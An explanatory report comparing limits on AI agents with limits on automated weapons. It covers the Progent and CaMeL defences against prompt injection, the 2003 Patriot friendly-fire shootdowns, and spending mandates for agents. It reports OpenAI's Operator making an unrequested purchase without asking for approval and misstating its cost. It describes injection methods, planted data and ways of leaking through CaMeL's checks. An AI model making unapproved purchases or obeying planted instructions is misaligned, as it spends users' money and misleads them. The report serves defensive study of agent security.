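Six per cent of policy updates needed approval. If a task involves five updates, and expansions occur independently, about 27 per cent of tasks would interrupt the user at least once (1 − 0.94⁵). That means far fewer interruptions than asking about every call, but somebody running a hundred such tasks a day would still get about 30 approval requests.

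GPT-4o is also an old model, and it was easy to attack successfully. Attacks on Anthropic's newer Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 0.5 per cent with it. Progent stopped more than nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on each model, but far fewer worked on Sonnet 4 in the first place.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), designed by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to use two language models and expose only one of them to untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes CaMeL's parts. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts information from emails and documents but can't use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the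 program and makes the tool calls.

Suppose a user asks CaMeL to send a report to the address in some meeting notes. The privileged model writes a plan to open the notes, have the quarantined model find the address, and send the report there. If the notes also contain an instruction to send the payroll file, CaMeL does not send it, because the plan has no such step and the model that wrote the plan never receives the notes.

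But an attacker who can edit the notes could replace the address, which would send the report to the wrong person without changing the plan. To prevent this, the interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy and allows or denies the call. Here the policy could block the call because the address came from the notes and its owner isn't allowed to read the report. If the user had typed the address, the call could go ahead.

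CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities. They determine where a piece of data can go, unlike the 1966 capabilities, which were listed for each job and determined what that job could reach.

### What CaMeL costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with CaMeL's policies on and off. The table shows their results next to Progent's.

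| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% without Progent, 1.0% with it | About the same |
| Progent, ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% without Progent, 3.9% with it | About the same |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo banking | GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 with policies off, 0 of 231 with them on | 66.7% off, 37.5% on |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 4 of 382 with policies off, 0 of 357 with them on | 70.8% off, 37.5% on |

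The CaMeL rows don't include an undefended agent. Even with its policies off, CaMeL keeps the two models separate, and that separation alone stopped about 99 per cent of the attacks. Garby and colleagues explain that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack require an action that would never appear in the plan. For example, an attacker can't get money out of a plan that only summarises transactions.

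In this test, the policies stopped the last 1 per cent or so of attacks, but the agent completed roughly half as many tasks. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test had only 16 different tasks, each run three times. The counts also leave out the attacked runs that never finished.

Other researchers describe a smaller loss of performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL performs tasks comparably to an undefended agent, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, calls the loss "comparatively modest". The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. Several of the banking tasks involve reading a document and then moving money, which the policies are meant to restrict. The problem also appears outside banking and in systems other than CaMeL. Garby and colleagues report that a different system with similar policies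 completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks before its developers switched the policies on and 8 afterwards. CaMeL completed 7.

The policies added little on the benchmark, but they may still be worth keeping. A benchmark's attacks are fixed, so good results on one are weak evidence of security, as they are with decoys. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. They succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time with no defence, 23.1 per cent against CaMeL's normal policies and never against its strictest mode.

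The tags can also miss leaks. Garby and colleagues describe a plan that sets a flag to "yes", changes it to "no" if an account balance is low, and sends an email if the flag is still "yes". If the balance is high, the line that changes the flag never runs, so the interpreter never tags the flag as secret. The email goes out, and the recipient learns that the balance is high. An attacker can't write the plan, so this leak happens only if the plan is badly written.

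They also found that CaMeL can leak data after a plan fails. It retries the plan in a loop that the interpreter doesn't track, and whether a policy blocked the last attempt reveals one bit of information about the secret data. One bit reveals little, but 20 are enough to identify any whole number up to about a million, such as a bank balance.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes some of the difficulty to Python, which has features that make it hard to analyse a plan before running it, and suggests a smaller language built for the purpose. Garby and colleagues built such a language and wrote computer-checked proofs that its tracking is correct. Their agent, Randori, completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2, with its checks always on.

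### Tasks that nobody can scope in advance

Least privilege requires knowing in advance which permissions a task needs. If the task is "do what this email asks", nobody knows that until the agent has opened the email, and an attacker may have written part of it. A genuine to-do list and an attacker's planted sentence both reach the agent as text in the email, and following either would require more permissions.

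Progent sends this problem to an approver, who has to tell a reasonable expansion from a malicious one. CaMeL has more trouble, because the privileged model must write a plan without seeing the email. In Garby and colleagues' tests with the policies off, the model got around this when a task told it to follow the instructions in a file. It wrote a plan with a branch for every available tool and let the file determine which branches to run. Whoever wrote the file could then control the agent again, and an attack succeeded.

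Randori handles such tasks by letting a plan declare in advance that it will trust a particular piece of outside data, which is called endorsement. The model has to do this before reading anything untrusted, so an attacker can't persuade it to endorse anything. Without endorsement, the share of tasks Randori completed fell from 75 to 62.5 per cent with one model and from 64.6 to 54.2 per cent with another. But the model may endorse too much, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the design prevents this.

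A model that writes its own limits can also get them wrong by mistake. In Progent, an ambiguous request can produce a policy broader than the user wanted. The solver wouldn't detect this, because it only compares each new policy with the previous one. If the first policy is too broad, every narrowing of it may be too broad as well.

Agents that operate a screen are harder to limit. A rule can check the recipient field in a tool for sending email, but a click is only a position on the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, point out that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that position. The agent therefore has to recognise a button from an image first, and its limits depend on that recognition being right, as a missile's do. Progent doesn't cover these agents.

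Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to them by having the privileged model write a plan with a branch for everything it expects might appear. These plans have about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of each consists of fallbacks that never run. An average AgentDojo plan has about 5 tool calls and 4 branches.

The CaMeL version reportedly kept up to 57 per cent of the undefended agent's performance when allowed five attempts per task. Of 109 tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had completed, it completed 62 within five attempts and 31 on the first. Results depended mainly on the model that wrote the plan, so today's stronger models would probably do better, although they still couldn't plan for unpredictable screens.

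The separation also doesn't protect against decoys. An attacker can make an advertisement look like a cookie notice, and if the plan includes closing cookie notices, the agent may click on it. Foerster and colleagues tried adding a second model to check what the first one recognised. Narrow checks missed some of the fakes, and broader ones flagged too many legitimate pages. A second sensor on a missile would similarly reject more of the real tanks.

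### Trusted places with untrusted contents

Allowlists for agents often name a place, such as a website, a folder or a Slack channel. An allowlist can keep an agent on one website, but it doesn't control what people post there. The closed sea range where a missile hit the Jag Vivek had the same weakness, because the limit kept the missile inside the range but couldn't keep other ships out.

Randori failed in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked it to read a file and make the payment described there. It opened the right file and used the right payment tool, but an attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The rules could only have prevented this by refusing all payments based on files, including the one the user wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues had encountered the same attack with CaMeL and treated it as outside what CaMeL is meant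 to prevent.

Attackers can also influence an agent's permitted actions without planting any instruction. If an agent may book any hotel on a travel site, a hotel could write its listing so that the model prefers it. Shi and colleagues exclude these attacks from Progent's scope because the agent's task requires permission to make such bookings.

A missile can only attack what it finds or leave it alone, but software has more options. CaMeL can let an agent summarize a website while preventing it from using a bank account number found there. A program can also store a digital fingerprint of a file that isn't supposed to change, and reject the file if the fingerprint no longer matches. This doesn't work for bills, which are different every month, so a rule about them has to limit the payee and the amount instead.

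## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: a target class drawn too widely

In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British jet over Kuwait because the jet met every condition for one of the battery's target classes. The Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. A battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, where computers classify whatever the radar tracks and a crew watches the results on a screen. Brimstone and Harpy fly away from their operators, but a Patriot crew stays with the battery and can stop a launch.

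The Patriot's job in the invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary. But it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal much as Harpy does.

RAF Tornado ZG710 was flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait just before midnight, British time, on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, describes roughly this sequence:

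1. The Tornado, the second of a pair, began its descent towards the base from about 18,000 feet.
2. The Patriot tracked it and sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. No answer came.
3. The track met all the programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew saw a symbol for one coming straight at them.
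4. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

The crew followed their rules of engagement. The board of inquiry partly blamed the programmed criteria, which were "very broad" because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

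The board also named seven other contributory factors:

- The rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile and firing on it.
- The Army trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It taught them to recognise generic threats, and gave less attention to Iraq's weapons or to false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and couldn't see the wider picture of air traffic.
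- Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery could send only the encrypted Mode 4 query.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- Planners had written the return procedures without considering where the Patriot batteries were.
- The instructions for flying without a working IFF were misleading.

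Several checks missed the transponder fault. The ground crew tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and an RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any query during the mission. It suspected a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. There were procedures for a failed IFF, but the airmen had no reason to use them. The missing Mode 1 codes may not have mattered much, since a power failure could have disabled both modes.

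The board of inquiry found that the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures. Before its findings came out, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* had relayed reports that the plane missed the zone cleared for returning aircraft.

### A flight profile in place of a judgement

Whether something is a hostile missile depends on what it is and who sent it. A radar can't observe either of these directly, so the Patriot checks the object's flight profile and whether it answers a query. A real anti-radiation missile passes this check, but so can a jet with a broken transponder that is coming in to land. (Rules for AI agents that spend money have a similar gap, because software can check a price but not whether a purchase is sensible.)

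The exact criteria are not public, but a simplified version shows why a worldwide list of missiles made the class so wide. Suppose the software accepts any track that at least one missile type on its list could produce. Adding a type to the list can then widen the range of accepted tracks but never narrow it. Removing the types that Iraq didn't have would therefore have excluded some friendly aircraft without excluding any missile that Iraq could fire.

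The narrower rule depends on good intelligence. If Iraq had secretly bought another type of missile, the rule might have missed it, and the Patriot crew would have been the ones in danger. A worldwide list also presumably let the Army send a battery anywhere without reprogramming it. These are decent reasons for a broad default, but they don't explain why nobody narrowed it for a war the coalition had months to prepare for.

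The software could also have required the match to last longer. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew facing a real missile doesn't have time to wait. The board says this crew had about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different things, such as the total time available and the time left for the final decision.

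### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

A broad target class is more of a problem when very few of the objects in the sky are hostile, as in Iraq. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles engaged by Patriots and 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile.

Suppose the software recognises all *M* real missiles but mistakes a fraction *e* of the *F* friendly flights for missiles. Then the fraction of its alarms that are false is *Fe* / (*Fe* + *M*). The table uses the board's figures for *F* and *M* and invented values for *e*.

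| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

In the second row, the software correctly identifies 99.9 per cent of friendly flights. A crew member who knows this may assume that an alarm is 99.9 per cent likely to be real, but the chance is below 20 per cent. For even half of the alarms to be real, the software could make no more than one mistake in about 4,600 flights.

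Counting flights also understates the problem, because many Patriot fire units could misclassify the same flight. The coalition had about 60 units. If each had observed every flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three false alarms. Not every unit could see every flight, but a unit could also classify the same aircraft more than once. The board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions".

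Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But US units engaged only 11 targets in the war, as Hawley points out, so 18 per cent of their engagements were against their own side. The software's error rate was probably higher than one in 20,000, because these figures count only launches and crews may have caught other mistakes in time.

The figures are worse still for anti-radiation missiles, the class in which the system put the Tornado. Nine of the 11 engagements were against real ballistic missiles, and another was against a US Navy F/A-18 that the system classified as a ballistic missile. So the Tornado was the only thing a US Patriot crew engaged as an anti-radiation missile in the whole war. When a class has almost no real targets, nearly every alarm for it will be false, however good the software is.

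The missing IFF reply was also weaker evidence than it seemed. If only 1 per cent of coalition flights had failed to answer a query, that would have been 410 friendly flights, or about 46 for each of the nine missiles. The Defense Science Board says Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises before it, so the true share may have been higher.

### The F/A-18 and the F-16

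After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to ensure a second look before any launch. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they left the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless somebody stops it, but had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system then couldn't fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, an error later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order caused them to fire. They launched the PAC-3, a missile that has its own seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. With no ballistic missile there, it homed in on the F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White,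 near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that White's last email home had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns.

The launchers' standby setting was the enforcement point, and it could stop any launch. But the command that prepared a launcher also removed this last barrier to firing. The director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Requiring a separate command to fire at a specific track would probably have prevented the accident.

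The missile's search area may also have been too large. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the physicist Theodore Postol argued that an interceptor should look for its target only within a limited area, but that these missiles made large course corrections to reach the jets. He also suggested that the false track came from batteries picking up each other's radar signals. Postol was not part of the investigation, and the Army did not comment beyond its official reports. If he was right about the search area, a smaller one might have saved White even after the mistaken launch.

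An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, also declined to blame the operators. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings.

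In the third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot took for an enemy missile system. Nobody was hurt. Government Executive reported that the crew had left the battery in automatic mode while they took cover, and that the radar then targeted the F-16 as a foe. The pilot seems to have assumed the radar was an enemy's because it was targeting the jet, an error much like the Patriot's misidentification of the F-16.

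### Why the crews trusted the system

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked the laboratory why operators had not been more alert. The general described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley traces part of the problem to the automatic mode's origin in Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Very few friendly objects would be there during a nuclear attack, so the software could reasonably treat almost everything as hostile. The Patriot, for which engineers adapted the mode, works much lower, among ordinary air traffic. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it instructed units in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

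This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraq's Scud missiles because the missiles left too little time for manual control. The Army came away very confident in the system, but the crews' trust rested partly on successes that may not have happened. President George H. W. Bush said that Patriots had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, but MIT Technology Review notes that a congressional investigation later put the figure at no more than four of 47. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

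Several operational tests before 2003 showed that the software could misclassify aircraft. Hawley found that developers didn't fully fix this and that the crews' training never covered it. The culture encouraged crews to trust the system "without question". They practised set routines, which work well until something unfamiliar appears on the screen. The Army had also reduced the crews' training and experience after 1991.

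Hawley had warned about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and so may be inclined to see the shootdowns as proof that the warning was right. But the Army's inquiry and the Defense Science Board came to similar conclusions about training and trust. Hawley puts most of the responsibility on the designers, trainers and commanders, because the operators did what the Army had taught them.

### What changed afterwards

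The quickest change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the Patriots from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This prevented further accidents, but Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such approval to be practical. No more of them came during the war, so the coalition never found out how much the restriction would have weakened its defence against them.

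In July 2003 an Army briefing on lessons from the war recommended operating Patriot manually and avoiding batteries that work in isolation. It also suggested relying more on procedures, such as setting aside safe areas for friendly aircraft, because electronic identification was unreliable. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for safe return corridors and repairs to Mode 4. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure.

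The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to decisions to fire, and taught operators to question the software's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, operators still moved on before they became proficient, and mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in tests of new software, most often when a test departed from its script.

Despite these criticisms, Hawley supports automatic operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because people operating the system manually couldn't keep up. In such an attack, a crew that distrusts the software too much would let missiles through. Automatic mode is easier to justify against several nearly simultaneous launches over empty desert than against one unexplained track near an air base.

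The frigate USS Stark suffered the opposite error on 17 May 1987, when an Iraqi jet hit it with two Exocet anti-ship missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that can shoot at incoming missiles by itself in automatic mode. The captain, Glenn Brindel, said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the crew normally kept it in manual mode because it might otherwise shoot at harmless aircraft, and that they were switching it to automatic when the first missile hit. The official inquiry, in records released by the Department of the Navy (2018), found instead that the gun was on standby throughout the attack, not even in manual mode. Automatic mode might not have saved the ship, because the missiles came from near the edge of the gun's blind zone, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. An operator had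 also switched off the audible warning for incoming missiles because it went off too easily.

### Would it have helped if a person had approved each shot?

According to the British account, a crew approved the shot at the Tornado. Hawley implies that batteries were generally in automatic mode at the time. If so, the crew may have decided only not to stop the launch. Either way, they had a chance to prevent it, but the symbol on their screen gave them no reason to.

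The value of approval depends on whether the person can notice mistakes that the software misses. One row of the table has 41 false alarms and nine real missiles. If a reviewer with separate information rejects 90 per cent of the false alarms, about four remain. If the reviewer simply trusts the software's label, all 41 remain. But the first reviewer will also reject some real missiles, and rejecting 10 per cent of them would let about one through. That was a serious danger in 2003, when commanders feared that Iraqi missiles carried chemical warheads.

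The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little information beyond what their own system gave them. With working communications, they might have learned that friendly jets were returning to Ali Al Salem. The RAF board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without an IFF reply. The crew also believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting seemed dangerous. A Patriot crew might face only one such decision in a war, so their problem was different from the approval fatigue of someone who clicks through dozens of software prompts a day.

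Requiring approval would probably have helped more in the other two incidents, because nobody decided to shoot at the F/A-18 and nobody was watching the screen when the Patriot targeted the F-16. The Tornado incident shows that a deliberate decision may add very little if the person making it has only the machine's output to go on.

People with more control over their weapons still shoot at friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Janes reports that Navy investigators blamed poor joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which roughly means that colleagues didn't challenge a mistake firmly enough.

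Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, according to US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). But Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired all three missiles. If so, a pilot probably made the decision, which would make the incident less like the Patriot shootdowns. On 4 December 2026 another American pilot ejected from an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The crews survived in both incidents.

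Tighter criteria for classifying missiles would have protected the Tornado even if the crew trusted their screen. If the criteria had excluded the Tornado's descent, the screen would have shown an unidentified aircraft, and the Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war.

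## AI agents that spend money: caps, mandates and what a written rule can check

In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs that its user had only asked it to find. The user, columnist Geoffrey Fowler, describes the test in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services to compare prices, but the logins also gave it access to the credit cards saved there, which the task didn't require. A few minutes after Fowler walked away from the computer, he got a phone alert about a purchase on Instacart.

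The eggs cost $13.19, more than double the $5.99 Operator had found on another site (which had a $20 minimum order). Fees and a tip made up the rest of the bill. Futurism quotes OpenAI's announcement that Operator "should ask for approval" before submitting an order. It didn't ask, and OpenAI told The Washington Post that this was a mistake. Operator's own check was the only one, since Instacart received an order from a logged-in customer with a saved card and had no reason to refuse it.

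A spending cap would have helped only if something other than Operator had applied it. Operator reported the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen hid some of the fees. If Fowler had told Operator to spend at most $20, it might have compared that limit with $19.68 and bought the eggs anyway. A card with a $20 limit would have refused the payment, because the card company sees the full charge. Operator also misread an amount in another of Fowler's tests, taking "-$13", the saving on a cheaper internet plan, for a price of $13 a month.

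### How payment mandates work

In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which moves such checks outside the agent. The user signs a mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy, and the companies that handle the purchase check the mandate.

In the first version of AP2, a user signed an "intent mandate" to have an agent buy something later. The mandate had machine-readable fields, such as the payment methods and expiry time, and a "prompt playback", which stated in plain language how the agent had interpreted the request. One AP2 example is a request for two concert tickets for up to $1,000, as close to the main stage as possible. A program can check the price against the $1,000 limit, but it can't tell whether a seat is close enough for this user.

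The merchant received the mandate and decided whether it was clear enough. It could ask the user to choose between three seating options, or sell the cheapest tickets that met the criteria. This left the judgement to a company that earns money from the sale, although refunds and complaints give merchants some reason to be careful.

Version 0.2, which the payments company Eco dates to April 2026, puts more of the user's wishes into fields that a program can check. As AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes it, a purchase in the user's absence works like this:

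1. The agent turns the user's request into a list of limits.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen controlled by ordinary software with no language model, shows the limits to the user, who approves them. The signed mandate includes the agent's public key, so another program can't use it.
3. The agent shops. When it finds something suitable, the merchant signs a record of the items and the price.
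4. The agent signs that specific purchase and presents it together with the limits the user approved.
5. The user's wallet (AP2 calls it a credential provider) checks the payment before it releases any payment details. The merchant checks the items, and its payment processor confirms that the payment details are for this purchase.

If the user is present, the user signs the final purchase, so the agent doesn't need a list of limits. Whether or not the user is present, ordinary code has to do the checking, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker.

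AP2's *Payment Mandate* and AP2's *Checkout Mandate* define the limits. The main ones are:

| Limit | What the program checks | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Is the amount within the range? | Wallet, and sometimes the card network |
| Total budget | Would this payment take the running total over the limit? | Wallet, and sometimes the card network |
| Frequency | Has enough time passed since the last payment? | Wallet, and sometimes the card network |
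| Shop | Is the shop on the list? | Wallet and merchant |
| Items | Are the product codes and quantities on the list? | Merchant |
| Expiry | Has the mandate expired? | Everyone who verifies the mandate |

In AP2's sample purchase, the user wants a particular pair of gold trainers from a particular shop for at most $200, and the mandate expires after an hour. The agent finds them for $199. None of this needs judgement, because the user has already chosen the shoes. If a mandate contains a limit that the checking software doesn't recognise, the software has to refuse the purchase, a fail-safe default.

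A mandate for one purchase would be dangerous if an agent could use it at several shops, so version 0.2 of AP2 forbids the agent from presenting it again unless the previous attempt was rejected. This safeguard is weak because it relies on the agent, which AP2 treats as untrusted, to follow the rule. A wallet could keep its own record and refuse a second use, and it already has to keep one for budgets and repeat purchases.

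The units are also inconsistent. AP2 defines the price limit as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of "100.50", which looks like dollars. If one company writes 20,000 to mean cents and another reads it as dollars, a $200 cap becomes a $20,000 cap.

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe announced a rival scheme, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, on 29 September 2025. It uses a payment token that works only at one merchant, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time. These limits are much like AP2's, but the token doesn't list acceptable products. At launch, the user confirmed each order in ChatGPT before paying. If the user missed a wrong product, the token would still allow the payment if it was within its limits. A check against AP2's list of items could catch the mistake.

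### Adoption by late 2026

PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, backed AP2 at its launch. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026) lets shops that sell through AI systems such as Google's Gemini choose whether to require mandates.

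There is much less evidence that people use mandates to buy things while they are away. In August 2026, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described users delegating purchases to agents as "the near future", and its sample agents used mock payment companies. According to the Universal Commerce Protocol, version 0.2 of AP2 also contradicts itself about which kinds of digital signature merchants may use.

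Software that accepts a mandate may not enforce all of it. FARIGATE, a small vendor's product for checking agents' actions, records total budgets and limits on repeat purchases but doesn't yet enforce them, according to its documentation. A user could sign a $300 budget and wrongly assume that the software will block spending above it.

### What happens to "a reasonable price"

Suppose someone needs an ink cartridge by Friday and wants to pay a reasonable price. The agent turns this request into "at most $60, from these shops, by Friday". The cartridge normally costs about $35. The table shows four possible offers.

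| Offer | Does it pass the rule? | Would the buyer want it? |
|---|---|---|
| One cartridge for $58 from a listed shop | Yes | No |
| Two cartridges for $66 from a listed shop | No | Probably |
| One cartridge for $34 from a good shop that isn't listed | No | Yes |
| One cartridge for $36 from a listed shop, arriving on Monday | Depends on what "by Friday" means | No |

The rule allows the $58 cartridge, which it should block, and blocks the pair and the unlisted shop, which it should allow. It also can't ensure delivery by Monday, because AP2's standard date limit applies to the payment. The agent could comply by paying on Thursday, whenever the order arrived, so the user would need a separate limit on the delivery date.

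Changing the cap doesn't solve this. A $40 cap would exclude the overpriced cartridge, but if a shortage raised the normal price to $45, the agent couldn't buy one. Whether a price is reasonable depends on what other shops charge, how many items are in the pack and how urgently the buyer needs them, all of which can change after the user signs. A price limit is a proxy for that judgement, much as the Patriot's criteria used flight profile as a proxy for hostility.

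A more complicated rule, such as "at most 10 per cent above the median price at five shops", might capture more of what the buyer means. But someone has to supply the five prices, and a seller who can influence them can raise the limit.

In a similar example, *Agents of Commerce* describes a buyer who tells an agent to get running shoes "the moment they go on sale". The agent asks the buyer to specify a top price, a size and a colour. If the top price is $100, the agent could buy shoes that always cost $99 but not a $200 pair reduced to $101, even though only the second pair is on sale.

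A limit can also cost the buyer money if the seller sees it. In an example from AP2's first version, a user is willing to pay up to 20 per cent extra for a jacket in green, and the user's agent puts this in a mandate. The merchant's agent reads the mandate and makes a higher-priced offer. The merchant has learned how much it can charge, although the sale may have been impossible otherwise, as AP2 claims. Version 0.2 puts the price limit in the payment mandate, which goes to the wallet, so the merchant often won't need to see it.

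### Letting the model judge

Alternatively, a language model can decide whether a price is reasonable, and it can consider things that nobody thought to put in a rule. When Fowler asked Operator for the full cost of the internet plan, it found a price increase in the small print that a simple price cap would have missed. The price would rise by $16 after an introductory period, which made the plan a bad deal.

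But the seller writes much of what the model reads. A shop can describe an ordinary price as a huge discount, or plant an instruction in the product listing. The model can also misread a page, as Operator did with the minus sign, or judge the same offer differently on two occasions.

A vague instruction also makes it harder to prove afterwards that the model got it wrong. If a user signs a $60 limit and the agent spends $75, the two numbers are enough to show a violation. If the user only asked for a reasonable price, the user and the company may both have a plausible case. This matters because AP2 mandates are meant to serve as evidence in disputes. That evidence can also count against the user. If an agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the order without noticing, the signed record shows that the user agreed to blue.

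A sensible compromise is to let the model judge offers within a cap that it can't change. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1 per cent of 1,000 offers. With a $60 cap on each purchase, those ten mistakes cost at most $600. Without a cap, one mistake could cost more. But the 1 per cent figure assumes that sellers aren't trying to cause mistakes. A cap on each purchase isn't enough if a seller finds wording that fools the model, because the seller can use it repeatedly.

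### How small purchases get around a cap

A cap of *c* dollars per purchase doesn't limit the number of purchases, so an agent can still spend *S* dollars by making *S*/*c* purchases, rounded up. With a $60 cap, it can spend $600 in ten purchases.

This can happen by accident. An agent may mistake a confirmation page for an error and order again, or a bug may keep it in a loop. It can also be deliberate. A dishonest seller can bill for one item in several parts, and an attacker can plant an instruction to keep each payment small. The agent itself may split a payment to finish its task. If a chair costs $90, it could make two payments of $45, each under the $60 cap.

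Suppose a faulty agent spends $50 every ten seconds. The table shows how much it spends under a cap of $60 per purchase, with and without a total cap of $300 and a cap of $120 in any 60 minutes.

| Caps | First minute | First hour | First day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 per purchase | $300 | $18,000 | $432,000 |
| $60 per purchase, $120 per hour | $100 | $100 | $2,400 |
| $60 per purchase, $300 in total | $300 | $300 | $300 |
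| All three | $100 | $100 | $300 |

Every payment in the table is under $60, so the cap on each purchase never stops the agent. The total cap limits the loss, but the agent reaches it within a minute. Adding the hourly cap gives the owner about two hours to notice the problem before the money runs out.

The hourly cap has to cover any 60-minute period. If it resets on the hour, the agent can spend $100 just before one o'clock and another $100 just after. AP2's standard settings for repeat payments include on demand, daily and longer intervals up to yearly, but not hourly. A user could approximate an hourly cap with a budget that expires after an hour, but would have to sign a new mandate every hour.

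A wallet that keeps a running total can also let an agent overspend when payments overlap. Suppose an agent has spent $260 of its $300 and sends two $40 payments at the same moment. If the wallet checks both before it adds either one to the total, each appears to bring the total to $300, so both go through and the agent spends $340. The wallet therefore has to reserve the money for one payment before it checks the other.

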